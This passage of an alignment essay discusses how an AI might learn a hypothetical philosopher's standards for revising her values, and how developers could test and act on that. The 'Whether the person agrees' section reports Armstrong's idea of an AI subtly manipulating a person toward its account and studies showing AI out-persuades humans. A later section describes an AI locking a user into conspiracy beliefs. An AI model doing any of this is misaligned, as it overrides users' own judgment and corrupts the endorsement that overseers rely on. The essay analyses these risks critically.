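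She then asks how the model reached its first interpretation, and learns that it looked for the shortest rule that fitted her verdict and applied that rule everywhere. She tells it that when she rejects a conclusion, it should look for the premise she doubts before inventing a rule. This correction applies to everything she has told the model, including her remarks about the repugnant conclusion. If the model had attributed her horror to a distrust of large numbers, it now has to work out which step in the argument she doubts.

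The model might then find that Ines once relied on an equally speculative probability in a published argument for asteroid defence. She might decide that the published argument was bad, or that she was wrong to reject the long shot. Ordinary training would fit the model to her original "no", but in Demski's scheme that answer is evidence, and she can change how much weight it gets.

How much this matters depends on how reliable her quick answers are. Suppose the model starts with odds of four to one that Ines would favour the long shot on reflection. If her quick verdicts match her considered ones nine times out of ten, her "no" changes the odds to nine to four in favour of rejection, a probability of about 69%. Now suppose she admits that far-fetched cases annoy her and that her quick verdicts on them are right only six times out of ten. The same "no" then leaves a probability of only about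 27% that she would reject the long shot on reflection, so her admission reverses the model's conclusion without adding any information about the charity.

This suits a reflective thinker much better than imitation does, because it lets her tell the model that a habit visible throughout her work is a fault. But the system still has to start with some way of learning from corrections. If it took every complaint to be about its tone, it would respond to "that isn't what I meant" by rephrasing its answer more politely, and would do the same when she complained about the politeness. This extreme case is unlikely, because language models already understand such remarks fairly well. But a subtler misreading could survive for a long time, since Ines can correct only what she notices. *Learning Normativity* also describes a research agenda rather than a working system.

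A further difficulty is that a very capable model may know in advance what Ines will say. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), imagines an AI that wants human guidance on whether some way of influencing people is manipulative. It can predict how people's answers will change with the way it presents the question. To get an honest correction, it has to choose a fair presentation, which is part of what it wanted to ask about. Similarly, if Ines's model can predict that she'll approve of the threshold view after reading one summary of the literature and the total view after reading another, it will be choosing her answer for her unless it already knows which summary she would consider fair.

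### How well current models judge arguments

Ines would have fewer corrections to make if the model were already good at philosophy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) measured part of this ability in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, and rated each critique for qualities such as correctness, clarity and how successfully it attacked a central part of the argument. They rated critiques because people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about who is right. For example, four raters gave similar overall scores, between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1, to an objection to approval voting.

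They tested whether each language model ranked pairs of critiques of the same text in the same order as a human rater, penalizing mistakes more when the human scores were further apart. Random ranking had an average error of 0.173. GPT-3.5 was only slightly better at 0.158, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an error of 0.080, the lowest of any model they tested.

Emery Cooper gave all the human ratings in this comparison, so the results partly measure how well a model can predict one careful person's judgment of arguments without training on her work. This is encouraging for Ines, since it suggests that much of what one philosopher looks for in an objection is what others look for too, and that models have already learned a good deal of it. Some of the models' errors may come from missing criteria peculiar to Cooper, but the error rate does not separate these from plain mistakes.

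Some of the errors are plain mistakes. One text in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes, and a person who thought there were no moral obligations could accept it. The moral claim enters with the second premise, and the raters gave between 0.95 and 1 to a critique that explained this. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, matching it to a familiar objection to arguments of this type without checking whether the objection applied.

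Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could also score well partly by relying on the length and style of the critiques, since those written by language models were disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. More capable models generally did better, so the models of 2026 would probably improve on these scores. But a model that judges objections well could still be unable to choose between the total view and the threshold view, because there are strong objections to both.

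A model must be able to use a method as well as recognise when others use it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests these abilities separately for the philosophy of law. Judges who work from the same statutes and precedents can reach different judgments because they disagree about what law is. One task tests whether a model understands such views, and the other tests whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. Developers would need to test both abilities separately for Ines, because a model could summarise her approach to population ethics well and then ignore it when reaching a verdict.

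Informal assessments of current models' philosophical ability are fairly favourable. Bentham's Bulldog places their answers below those of PhD students and above most undergraduates'. MacAskill, Dai's example of a reflective thinker, discussed how useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy in a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. MacAskill can tell which of its suggestions are worth pursuing, so a bad one wastes little of his time, but an AI that acted for him would have to reject the bad ones itself.

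### Philosophy and mathematics

Dai has warned for several years that AI may turn out to be much worse at philosophy than at mathematics and coding. AI training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has little of either. One philosopher might publish 80 papers in a career and change their mind about something important in five of them. Objections can take decades to appear, and philosophers have no agreed way to check whether an objection succeeds.

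A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and many of the mathematical results that AIs produced in 2026 came with such proofs. Suppose an AI makes a million attempts at a set of problems and 1,000 succeed. A proof checker picks out those 1,000, and developers can train the next model on them. If a judge of philosophy approved the 1,000 good attempts but also one in every 100 bad ones, it would let in nearly 10,000 bad attempts, and about nine-tenths of the new training data would teach the model to produce convincing mistakes.

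Even technical subjects contain conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues give the example that a proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement captures what people meant by the original question. They also found some evidence that skill with checkable problems does not carry over to conceptual ones. Many recent models can spend extra time reasoning before they answer, which has helped greatly with mathematics and code but made little difference to how they judged arguments. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with easily verified answers, and that the training does not generalise to philosophy.

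Dai has compared philosophy to human hands, which image generators kept drawing badly after they had learned to produce otherwise convincing pictures. The comparison shows that an AI's abilities can be very uneven. But mistakes in philosophy are harder to notice than mistakes in drawings of hands, since anyone can see that a hand with six fingers is wrong.

Dai also worries about the volume of arguments, since there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to settle a question. If every argument gets three replies, ten rounds produce 88,572 replies. An AI could write them in a day, but at ten minutes each, about what Cooper and colleagues needed to rate a short critique, a person would need more than seven years of full-time work to assess them all. Ines would have to let the AI choose which ones deserve her attention, although judging well which lines of argument to pursue is a large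 part of what she wanted it to learn from her.

Dai thinks AI could even slow philosophy down if it learns to make arguments persuasive faster than it learns to make them sound. In his 2026 interview with Forethought, he discussed how worried people should be about extremely persuasive AI, and whether the wisdom of leading systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Early signs of the problem have appeared in academic publishing. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, reports that philosophy journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. He still expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research eventually, and he welcomes this.

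### The case for expecting good philosophy from AI

Philosophers rarely have to wait for experiments, so an AI that could do philosophy well might do it very quickly. Dai has acknowledged this, and Bentham's Bulldog gives it as one of several reasons for optimism. Another is that evolution never selected people for being right about philosophical questions, yet general intelligence seems to have given them some philosophical knowledge anyway. Developers who deliberately train for philosophical ability might do better than evolution did. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

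One plan in that essay assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, until the AIs were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. Ines could do the first round of grading. But each later generation would learn her standards only through the previous one's understanding of them, and by the tenth she might not be able to tell an improvement on her method from a departure from it. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that equally competent philosophers might never converge.

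Under Carl Shulman's plan, which the essay calls arguably the most promising, developers would build several AIs that reason differently, for example by giving different weights to intuitions and simplicity. They would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and problems in science, and then trust its answers to philosophical questions. Ines could use the AIs' track records to set her own weights, but it is less clear whether she should accept the result. Simple theories may do well in physics because the physical world follows simple laws, which is no reason to expect her values to be simple. Accepting the result would also mean adopting a controversial view about how philosophy relates to science.

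Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates the ability to do philosophy from the disposition to do it in a particular way. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to get the ability by default, though perhaps later than people need it. He worries more about the disposition. He calls the philosophy he wants from AIs "human-like" instead of "correct" because he suspects that some questions, especially in ethics, have no objectively right method. Teaching an AI philosophy might then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. An AI that serves only Ines should be taught her method, but it must also be disposed to reason as she would want, even when another method would please her more.

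Carlsmith grants that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than almost anything else people want from AI. Developers can grade a system's short-term forecasts to learn whether to trust its long-term ones, but they never get comparable results for ethics. He still thinks people can make progress, for instance by studying how AIs revise their views when they can reflect in a contained setting, and by examining their reasoning as well as their conclusions. He would also collect examples of people extending a concept to a new case as it arises, which he thinks would be more useful than most academic papers. Ines's publications contain few such examples, because she wrote them after she had made up her mind. Her corrections to a model would supply many more, especially if developers also recorded the ones she later withdrew.

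## Testing whether the extraction is right

An AI has extracted Ines's meta-preferences correctly if it can answer a question she has not settled the way she would if she reasoned well by her own standard. Nobody can check this directly, because she has not done the reasoning yet, so developers can only test for signs that should accompany a correct extraction. Four tests seem practical, and each would miss a different error.

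| Test | How it works | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on new questions | The model predicts Ines's verdicts on questions she has never answered, and she then answers them | The model gets her verdicts right by copying a habit she would disown |
| Endorsement | Ines reads the model's account of how she does philosophy and says whether it is right | The account is wrong but so well argued that she accepts it |
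| Changes of mind | The model reads her work up to some date and predicts which views she later revised, and why | She changed her mind for bad reasons, and the model has learned to predict those |
| Stability | Developers reword or reorder the questions and see whether the model's verdicts stay the same | The model applies the wrong rule consistently |

Agreement is the easiest to measure, but it can conflict with stability. A perfect copy of Ines would share her sensitivity to the order of cases, so it would be unstable too. Suppose order alone decides her verdict on ten questions out of 100. A model whose verdicts on those ten don't change with the order will disagree with her on about five of them, so it can score only about 95% on agreement. A model that copied the order effect could score 100%, and developers who looked only at agreement would choose it.

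To test stability, someone has to decide when two wordings ask the same question. "Killing one person to save five" and "letting one person die to save five" might differ in a way that matters to Ines. A model that gave different verdicts on them could be unstable or could be correctly reflecting her views.

### Predicting changes of mind

When a thinker changes their mind and explains why, they show what they count as a reason to revise a view. To test whether a model has learned this, developers would train it on the thinker's work up to a cut-off date, then ask which views the thinker will revise, how likely each revision is, and what will cause it. They would store the answers before comparing them with the later record. They would also have to count false alarms and missed changes separately, because if a thinker revises five views out of 100 in a decade, a model that predicts no changes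 is correct on 95 of them but misses every revision.

MacAskill is a good subject because he has explained several of his changes of view in public. One concerns earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. In July 2015 he asked his colleagues at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers, what share of altruistic graduates open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. His answer was 15%. 80,000 Hours (2015) acknowledges that the team used to think at least a large proportion should. His reasons were mostly empirical. Effective altruist organisations reported a greater shortage of talent than of money, and a foundation with billions of dollars was looking for good ways to spend it.

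Another change concerns how unusual the present is. In September 2019, MacAskill argued in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that the present is very unlikely to be the most influential time. He suggested a starting probability of around one in 100,000 for this century. Evidence that multiplied the odds by 100 would raise this only to about one in 1,000. He thought anyone who reached a much higher figure had probably reasoned badly, partly because people have a poor record of judging how important events are. He returned to the question in a 2020 working paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, which he updated as late as July 2022.

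By 2025 he was telling 80,000 Hours that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". Since writing the article, he had been informally comparing two ways of making predictions. One extends long-run trends and assumes the present is nothing special, while the other starts from a detailed understanding of how things work. He had come to think the second had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much stronger. He admitted that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction tournaments, did not share many of his new views.

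MacAskill changed his method as well as his conclusion, so this is the kind of change an AI acting for him would most need to anticipate. A model trained on his work up to 2019 could not have predicted how the pandemic or AI research would go. But it might have predicted that a better track record would make him trust such reasoning more, since he distrusted it partly because of its record. Developers could test for this by giving the model a bare list of later events and asking how he would respond, so that the test would measure its knowledge of him rather than its ability to forecast pandemics.

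The model also has to get the reasons right. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objected that MacAskill's definition of influence was ambiguous and criticised both of his main arguments. If a model correctly predicted MacAskill's revision because it expected these objections to persuade him, the prediction should count as at best half right, because he gave different reasons in 2025. Developers would still be relying on MacAskill's own explanation of why he changed his mind.

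His recent work on population ethics is harder to score. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill says there are fairly strong arguments for the total view, but he finds four sets of its implications very unintuitive. One is that, with fixed resources, the best future might consist of endless copies of a few kinds of life. He proposes that each further experience of a very similar kind should add less value. This is compatible with the 2021 statement he signed on the repugnant conclusion, because a philosopher can think a theory adequate despite that conclusion and still look for one that avoids it, but a careless judge might call it a reversal. He described the proposal in Forethought's newsletter as probably his best idea ever from a purely intellectual perspective, though he does not claim that people should believe it outright.

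A model trained on data up to 2022 would have had some of the material for this view, but to predict the new theory it would have had to develop the theory itself. MacAskill opened *What We Owe the Future* by asking readers to imagine living through every life, and he now argues that if variety matters within one life, it should matter at least somewhat across lives.

Changes of view are also hard to date. MacAskill (2025) said in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the series of essays it introduced, on making the future better, had been about eight years in the making. A model with a 2024 cut-off could have picked up the ideas from his earlier talks or drafts, and would then be reporting a change instead of predicting one. His memory is not a reliable guide either, since in the 2025 interview he dated his sceptical article to 2017. The record can also exaggerate a change.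 80,000 Hours had promoted earning to give heavily as marketing, so its public emphasis in the early years probably overstated what the team believed.

### When the model has already read the later work

If a language model is trained on text from 2026, its training data probably describes all these changes. When developers ask it to predict what the MacAskill of 2019 will come to think, it can get a perfect score by recalling that data, without having learned anything about how he reasons. Training it further on his early work would not remove this information, and his later work might still affect its answers even if developers instruct it to ignore that work.

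Developers could instead train a new model only on text from before the cut-off, but they would have to exclude a lot of material. Forethought lists eight items by MacAskill from January 2026 alone, and other people's reviews, replies and podcast summaries would also reveal the answers. Old pages can contain later text. For example, the 2019 post includes a March 2020 correction to how he had stated his starting probability. Someone who downloaded that post today and dated it 2019 would train the model on a revision it was supposed to predict.

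Using an old model would avoid the problem, since GPT-3, for example, cannot have read a 2025 interview. But its failure would be little evidence of what a better model could do. Developers could also record a current model's predictions about the future and wait, which is the cleanest method but may take a decade. It might be quicker with Ines if she kept dated notebooks and never put them online, because developers could train the model on the early ones and test it on the later ones.

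The remaining difficulty is having too few cases. Suppose a model makes ten predictions about whether Ines will revise a view, and eight are correct. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the model could be nearly always right or less accurate than a coin toss. Guessing by tossing a fair coin would get at least eight out of ten right about 5.5% of the time.

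With 80 correct out of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 71% to 87%, but few philosophers publicly reconsider 100 views. Even if a model predicted all three of MacAskill's changes described above, the interval would be 29% to 100%. These calculations also assume that the predictions are independent, but his views on AI timelines and on the importance of the present changed together for related reasons. Developers could get more data by pooling results from many philosophers. That would show how well their extraction method works in general, but it might still be wrong about Ines.

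### Whether the person agrees with the account

Simply showing Ines the account and asking her whether it is right could fail, because she might reject a good account. Armstrong predicts in his research agenda that when an AI says "this is what you really prefer", people will almost inevitably say no. He thinks they would object more to the way the AI imposed the answer than to the answer itself. In the comments he imagined a person insisting that their true preferences differ from the AI's version in subtle ways.

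He suggests that the AI construct a first version and then refine it with the person. He also suggests that designers who were confident the result was pretty safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change the result when they felt like it, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less.

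Involving Ines in writing the account seems sensible, since she can correct mistakes as they arise, though she may become attached to it because she helped. If the designers nudged her towards an account, her agreement would be almost no evidence that it was right, so they would need some other reason to believe it before nudging her.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he is open to AIs sometimes nudging people in ways they would consider better on reflection, but he opposes having AIs promote a particular moral view. He also worries that subtle flattery could reinforce the ethical views people already have. Ines might therefore endorse an account that only repeats her present opinions, and that account would fail her as soon as she wanted to revise one.

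There is now fairly strong evidence that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them and could win cash bonuses. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

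Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the groups they tested, persuasiveness depended more closely on the number of factual claims than on the number of accurate ones, and people largely could not tell which claims were accurate. The AI's lead was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. These were policy questions, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. Ines may be harder to persuade about her own method. But developers who rewarded a model for getting its accounts endorsed would also be training it to persuade.

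A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, left to herself, Ines would accept a correct account 80% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. She is then four times as likely to accept a correct account as an incorrect one. Now suppose the AI argues for its account and persuades her in half the cases where she would have refused, which is close to the rate in the experiments. She would then accept a correct account 90% of the time and an incorrect one 60% of the time, making her only 1.5 times as likely to accept a correct account.

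### Safeguards

Someone other than the AI that produced the account should ask Ines about it, and should gain nothing if she agrees with it. This removes the motive to persuade her, but a questioner can also influence her by accident, and another AI built from the same model might share the misreading it is supposed to detect. The questioner should probably also write briefly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it but was still about as persuasive as they were.

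Developers could also ask Ines again later whether she accepts the account. When the researchers contacted people five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Ines still accepts the account after most of a year without discussing it with the AI, persuasion is a less likely explanation. But most people in the experiments had talked for only about 15 minutes, and an assistant that Ines used every day could keep influencing her. She might also reject a correct account because she had forgotten the good arguments that led her to accept it.

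A blind comparison would keep Ines from rejecting an account just because a machine wrote it. She would read four accounts of how she handles some type of problem, one from the AI and three from rivals, such as a colleague who knows her work or a model of the typical philosopher in her field. An editor would rewrite all four in the same plain style so that she could not go by her favourite phrases, as readers could in the Dennett experiment. If she were guessing, she would choose the AI's account for at least four out of five types of problem only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be unlikely to be chance. But the best of the four accounts may still be poor, and all four may share an error if they draw on the same published work.

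Developers could measure how carefully she reads by planting errors. With her consent, they would reverse a claim in some of the accounts. For example, an account might say she trusts simple theories over strong reactions when the AI had concluded the opposite. If she accepted the altered versions as readily as the originals, her endorsement would be very weak evidence that the originals were right. The choice blindness experiments suggest this could easily happen. If she caught every reversal, developers would know she notices large errors, but the AI's real mistakes are likely to be subtler, such as a slightly wrong view of when she lets a principle give way.

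## What the AI should do while the meta-preferences remain unsettled

Some of these tests could take a decade, and Ines will want her AI to act for her long before then. An AI that is still unsure how she wants her values to form has four broad choices. It can lock in its best synthesis and act on it, act only where every plausible interpretation of what she wants agrees, leave the difficult decisions to her, or keep her options open and wait.

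### One decision under three readings

Suppose the AI manages a charitable fund for Ines, and three readings of her meta-preferences fit the evidence. On the first, she prioritizes simplicity, which leads her to the total view. On the second, she balances simplicity against her initial reactions, which leads her to the threshold view. On the third, she keeps to her initial reactions and rejects anything that moves the world towards the vast population. The AI gives these readings probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%.

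The fund can pay for a settlement where a great many extra people will have lives barely worth living, or it can improve the lives of a smaller population. It can also keep the money for ten years, and we'll assume Ines will have settled her view by then. If it waits, the money will achieve a fifth less than it could now.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume that each moral theory gives every option a choiceworthiness score, which represents the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Their default rule is to multiply each score by the probability of the theory, add up each option's results and choose the option with the highest total. The same calculation works for readings of a person. The scores below are invented.

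| Option | Simplicity first (40%) | Balance (30%) | Reactions first (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the settlement | 10 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| Improve existing lives | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Wait | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |

Waiting comes out best although no reading ranks it first. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends this approach against two simpler rules. "My Favorite Theory" follows whichever theory the person finds most probable. An AI following this rule would fund the settlement, which is the worst option on both of the other readings. "My Favorite Option" chooses the option most likely to be best, which here is improving existing lives, with a probability of 60%. Both rules ignore how much is at stake on each reading.

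But the table assumes that a point on one reading is worth the same as a point on another. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, a theory may fix only the relative sizes of the differences between options. Multiplying all its scores by any positive number *k*, or adding a constant to them, then doesn't change what the theory implies. Adding a constant to one reading's scores doesn't affect the AI's decision, since every option's total changes equally, but multiplying them can. If *k* multiplies the scores on the simplicity reading, the three totals become 4*k* − 3, 0.8*k* + 6 and 3.2*k* + 4.8.

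| *k* | Pay for the settlement | Improve existing lives | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2 | **6.2** | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.8 | **8** |
| 20 | **77** | 22 | 68.8 |

The AI should improve existing lives if *k* is below 0.5, pay for the settlement if it is above 9.75, and otherwise wait. One argument for a large *k* is that, on the total view, the value of the settlement grows with the number of people in it. But then a reading with enormous stakes could determine how Ines's money is spent even if it is improbable, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For example, if the AI gave the simplicity reading a probability of only 1% and split the rest evenly, it would pay for the settlement once *k* passed about 644.

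One way to limit it is variance voting, which rescales each theory so that its scores have the same variance. If the AI measures variance over these three options, their totals become about 0.84, 1.26 and 1.76, and waiting wins again. But the variance depends on which options the AI includes. Ines may also think that a theory with higher stakes should get more weight, which is another meta-preference for the AI to learn.

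The case for waiting also depends on Ines settling her view by then. Suppose that if she doesn't, the AI will have to improve existing lives on the same evidence it has now. Waiting then beats acting today only if she has more than about a 53% chance of settling it, and a chance that high is optimistic for a question in population ethics.

### Which of her selves to serve

The three readings are guesses about Ines as she is now, but she may also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models a person as a succession of selves who score the AI's actions differently. Bob, for example, does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he scores that as −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further theory it shows him as +100. If the AI adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is zero after two theories and positive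 from the third onward.

An AI that serves only Bob's initial preferences protects him from conspiracy theories if he starts out uninterested in them. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will draw him back if he loses interest. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Initial preferences can also lead a person into a life they will hate. Derek, an example adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one, so an AI that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop.

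An AI that served only Ines as she is now would have a reason to keep her away from arguments that might change her mind. If it served only Ines as she will be in 20 years, it would have a reason to steer her towards whichever view was easiest to satisfy.

The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. The paper's most cautious proposal permits the AI to act only if every self the person could become would judge the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks one that it could not improve for one self without making things worse for another.

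The AI could apply the same rule to its three readings of Ines. If leaving the money untouched forever scores 0 on all of them, the rule excludes the settlement, because one reading scores it at −10. The rule permits both waiting and improving existing lives, but it doesn't determine which to do, since waiting scores higher on the simplicity reading and improving lives scores higher on the other two. If the simplicity reading scored improving lives at −1 instead of 2, the rule would permit only waiting. The more readings the AI takes seriously, the less it can do, and in Bob's case it can do nothing.

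The selves in this model cannot directly express a preference about how they change. The paper suggests adding such meta-preferences. This would suit Ines, who would accept a new view of population ethics if an argument had convinced her and reject it if the AI had flattered her into it. But the AI would again have to distinguish good arguments from manipulation.

### Lock-in and the possibility of moral facts

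Armstrong is drawn to utility functions because they are stable, but that stability worries Dai. In the comments on Armstrong's 2019 theory, Dai supposed that moral realism is true and the correct theory is total hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain. A synthesis of personal preferences might then devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to what that theory values, which Dai said would be terrible. On such a theory, value rises roughly in proportion to the resources devoted to it. If that share were 1% and people used the rest for things the theory counts as worthless, the universe would contain about 1% of the value it could have had.

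Dai said he was quite uncertain about metaethics, the study of the nature of morality and values, and did not want to make plans that committed him to one answer. He did not claim that realism is true.

Armstrong replied that realism was ill-defined, but that he would defer to anyone who had a specific metaethics and compelling reasons for following it. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would, because realism had seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on the subject. He also expected the synthesis to reflect most metaethical positions. Of the six Dai had listed, he thought four would show up in the result, one would partially, and one "maybe very partially". If strong evidence emerged for either of the last two, designers could add it to the synthesis, or tell people about it and let their changed views enter that way. Even without such evidence, he was willing to add some realist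 assumptions, because he thought this would only shift the result slightly, from one adequate outcome to another.

Armstrong expected the synthesis to reflect two positions poorly, and both are among the three that Dai classes as realism or relativism, so Armstrong's answer is weakest on the positions that worry Dai most. The synthesis would also weight a realist's views by how strongly people hold them, which may have little to do with how likely they are to be true. If moral facts exist, they apply equally to people who have never thought about them. New evidence can enter the synthesis only while someone can still change it.

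A commenter added that some people believe their actions matter infinitely more if realism is true. The AI could treat this belief as an overriding meta-preference to act as if realism were true. In the fund example, *k* would then be infinite. The commenter warned that the results could be unpredictable if realism is false.

### People who are confident and ill-informed

Ines at least wants to correct her mistakes. Tomas wants his values to match whatever the leader of his movement teaches, and has never asked how the leader arrives at those teachings. He also likes his neighbours, whom the leader condemns. Suppose his liking for them has a weight of 10 and his wish to follow the leader a weight of 15. If the weight of the wish is subtracted from the weight of the liking, as in Armstrong's robot example, none of the liking remains.

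Armstrong would give more weight to the object-level preferences of someone like Tomas. If the AI halved the weight of the meta-preference from 15 to 7.5, the liking would keep a weight of 2.5. But the same adjustment would harm people who apply to work for the prejudiced employer. If the employer's prejudice has a weight of 10 and the sincere wish to be rid of it has a weight of 15, halving the weight of the wish would leave the prejudice with a weight of 2.5. The AI therefore has to know which meta-preferences are ill-informed before it reduces the weight of any of them.

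Facts will sometimes show that a person's values are mistaken by his own standard. If Tomas would leave the movement on learning that its leader sells his teachings to the highest bidder, the AI can discount Tomas's loyalty on that basis. If he would stay loyal whatever he learned, any mistake he is making is about how people should form their values, and correcting it requires a standard he does not accept.

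Dai thought that if realism or relativism is right, preventing a terrible outcome would require "metaphilosophical paternalism", which Armstrong's scheme does not include. He did not define the term in that exchange, but it presumably means overriding people's own views on how to reflect when those views are bad enough. Whoever did this might override the wrong people. For example, a designer who distrusted long abstract arguments could decide that Ines's wish to follow them was ill-informed.

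A milder policy would let Tomas live by his leader's teachings but not use the AI to bind his future self to them. This is still paternalistic, since he may want to bind himself, but it requires much less confidence about how he ought to think.

### Leaving hard choices to the person

In the fund example, learning more could in principle resolve all the AI's doubts about Ines, but some choices may stay difficult even when everyone has all the relevant information. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang says that two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture. A common argument that they are not equal is that a small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary for the architect, need not settle the choice.

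Chang proposes that machines should recognise these hard choices and ask people to resolve them. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, she says that people can do this by committing to one option, which creates a new reason in its favour. Someone who commits to becoming a philosopher then has more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer. On this view a machine cannot commit for a person, so even if it predicted perfectly what Ines would commit to, she would not have the reason that committing would give her.

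The interviewer objected that an AI that ignored hard choices would still do well in most cases. Chang compared such an AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices has to be bad, but a child who always followed them would become the person the parents wanted.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang to build simplified versions of such a system. In recruitment, the system would rank the candidates, flag a hard choice, and ask the hiring committee to clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would change how the algorithm treats later candidates. If Ines's AI worked this way, one commitment about the fund could affect its decisions on many other questions, possibly more than she intended.

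The AI would also have to recognise which choices are hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options, and that involving a human is not enough in many settings. One difficulty is the number of hard choices a person would have to consider. If an AI made 2,000 decisions a day for Ines and 1% were hard, spending 15 minutes on each hard one would take her five hours.

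Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, and holds that a person may flip a coin when uncertain but not when options are on a par. Flipping a coin seems reasonable when choosing between two sealed boxes, but the AI knows enough about the fund to do better than choose at random. The distinction matters to Ines mainly because a system that asked her to commit whenever the scores were close would treat all her unfinished philosophy as something to decide, and could end her inquiry into a question that has an answer.

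### Designs that do not depend on one view of morality

*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (Dai, 2025) gives a general reason for caution. As an intern in a cryptography department, Dai had to find a weakness in a random-number generator that a confident colleague had invented for a product. He had no experience with such work but broke the generator quickly. Episodes like this teach cryptographers to use algorithms that have survived years of attack. Philosophers have no equivalent, and they can rarely refute an idea so decisively, because its defender can always accept the unwelcome implication.

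Dai objects to building highly consequential systems that depend on invented metaethical theories, though not to inventing the theories. If designers align an AI with human preferences and moral realism is true, the AI has the wrong target. If they build it to follow objective moral truths and there are none, the result could be disastrous. If they assume that people cannot be wrong about their values, the AI will not help people who are wrong about them. He suspects many alignment researchers make this last assumption without noticing, by ignoring how people should think about their values. He would like designers to explain why their scheme leads to a good or acceptable outcome under every plausible metaethical position.

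The four choices open to Ines's AI fare differently on this test.

| What the AI does | If there are moral facts independent of what she prefers | If there are not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes its best synthesis | She gets a bad result unless her values happen to match the facts, and she cannot correct it later | She gets what she wants now, provided the AI has read her correctly |
| Acts only where the readings agree | The readings may all be wrong, but the AI seldom acts on them | The AI leaves much of what she wants undone |
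| Returns hard choices to her | She may commit herself to a mistake | Her commitment can settle the matter |
| Keeps her options open | She may discover the facts while she can still use them | She bears the cost of delay and may learn nothing |

Keeping options open works best when delay does little harm, but it is not neutral. If the fund could save lives this year and morality requires people to save lives when they can, waiting is a serious wrong. The example doesn't show this because it gives waiting a score of 8 on every reading.

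Several commenters doubted Dai's analogy. One pointed out that every well-studied metaethical theory has known problems, so there is nothing safe to use instead. Dai answered that he was comparing the overconfidence common in both fields. Another commenter thought it odd to warn people against relying on their own metaethics while encouraging them to solve metaphilosophy. Dai replied that philosophers have put much more effort into metaethics, so they are less likely to have overlooked a solution there that everyone would accept. He did not think such a solution very likely in metaphilosophy either. If both routes look too hard, he wants researchers to tell company leaders, governments and the public, and to support a pause in AI development.

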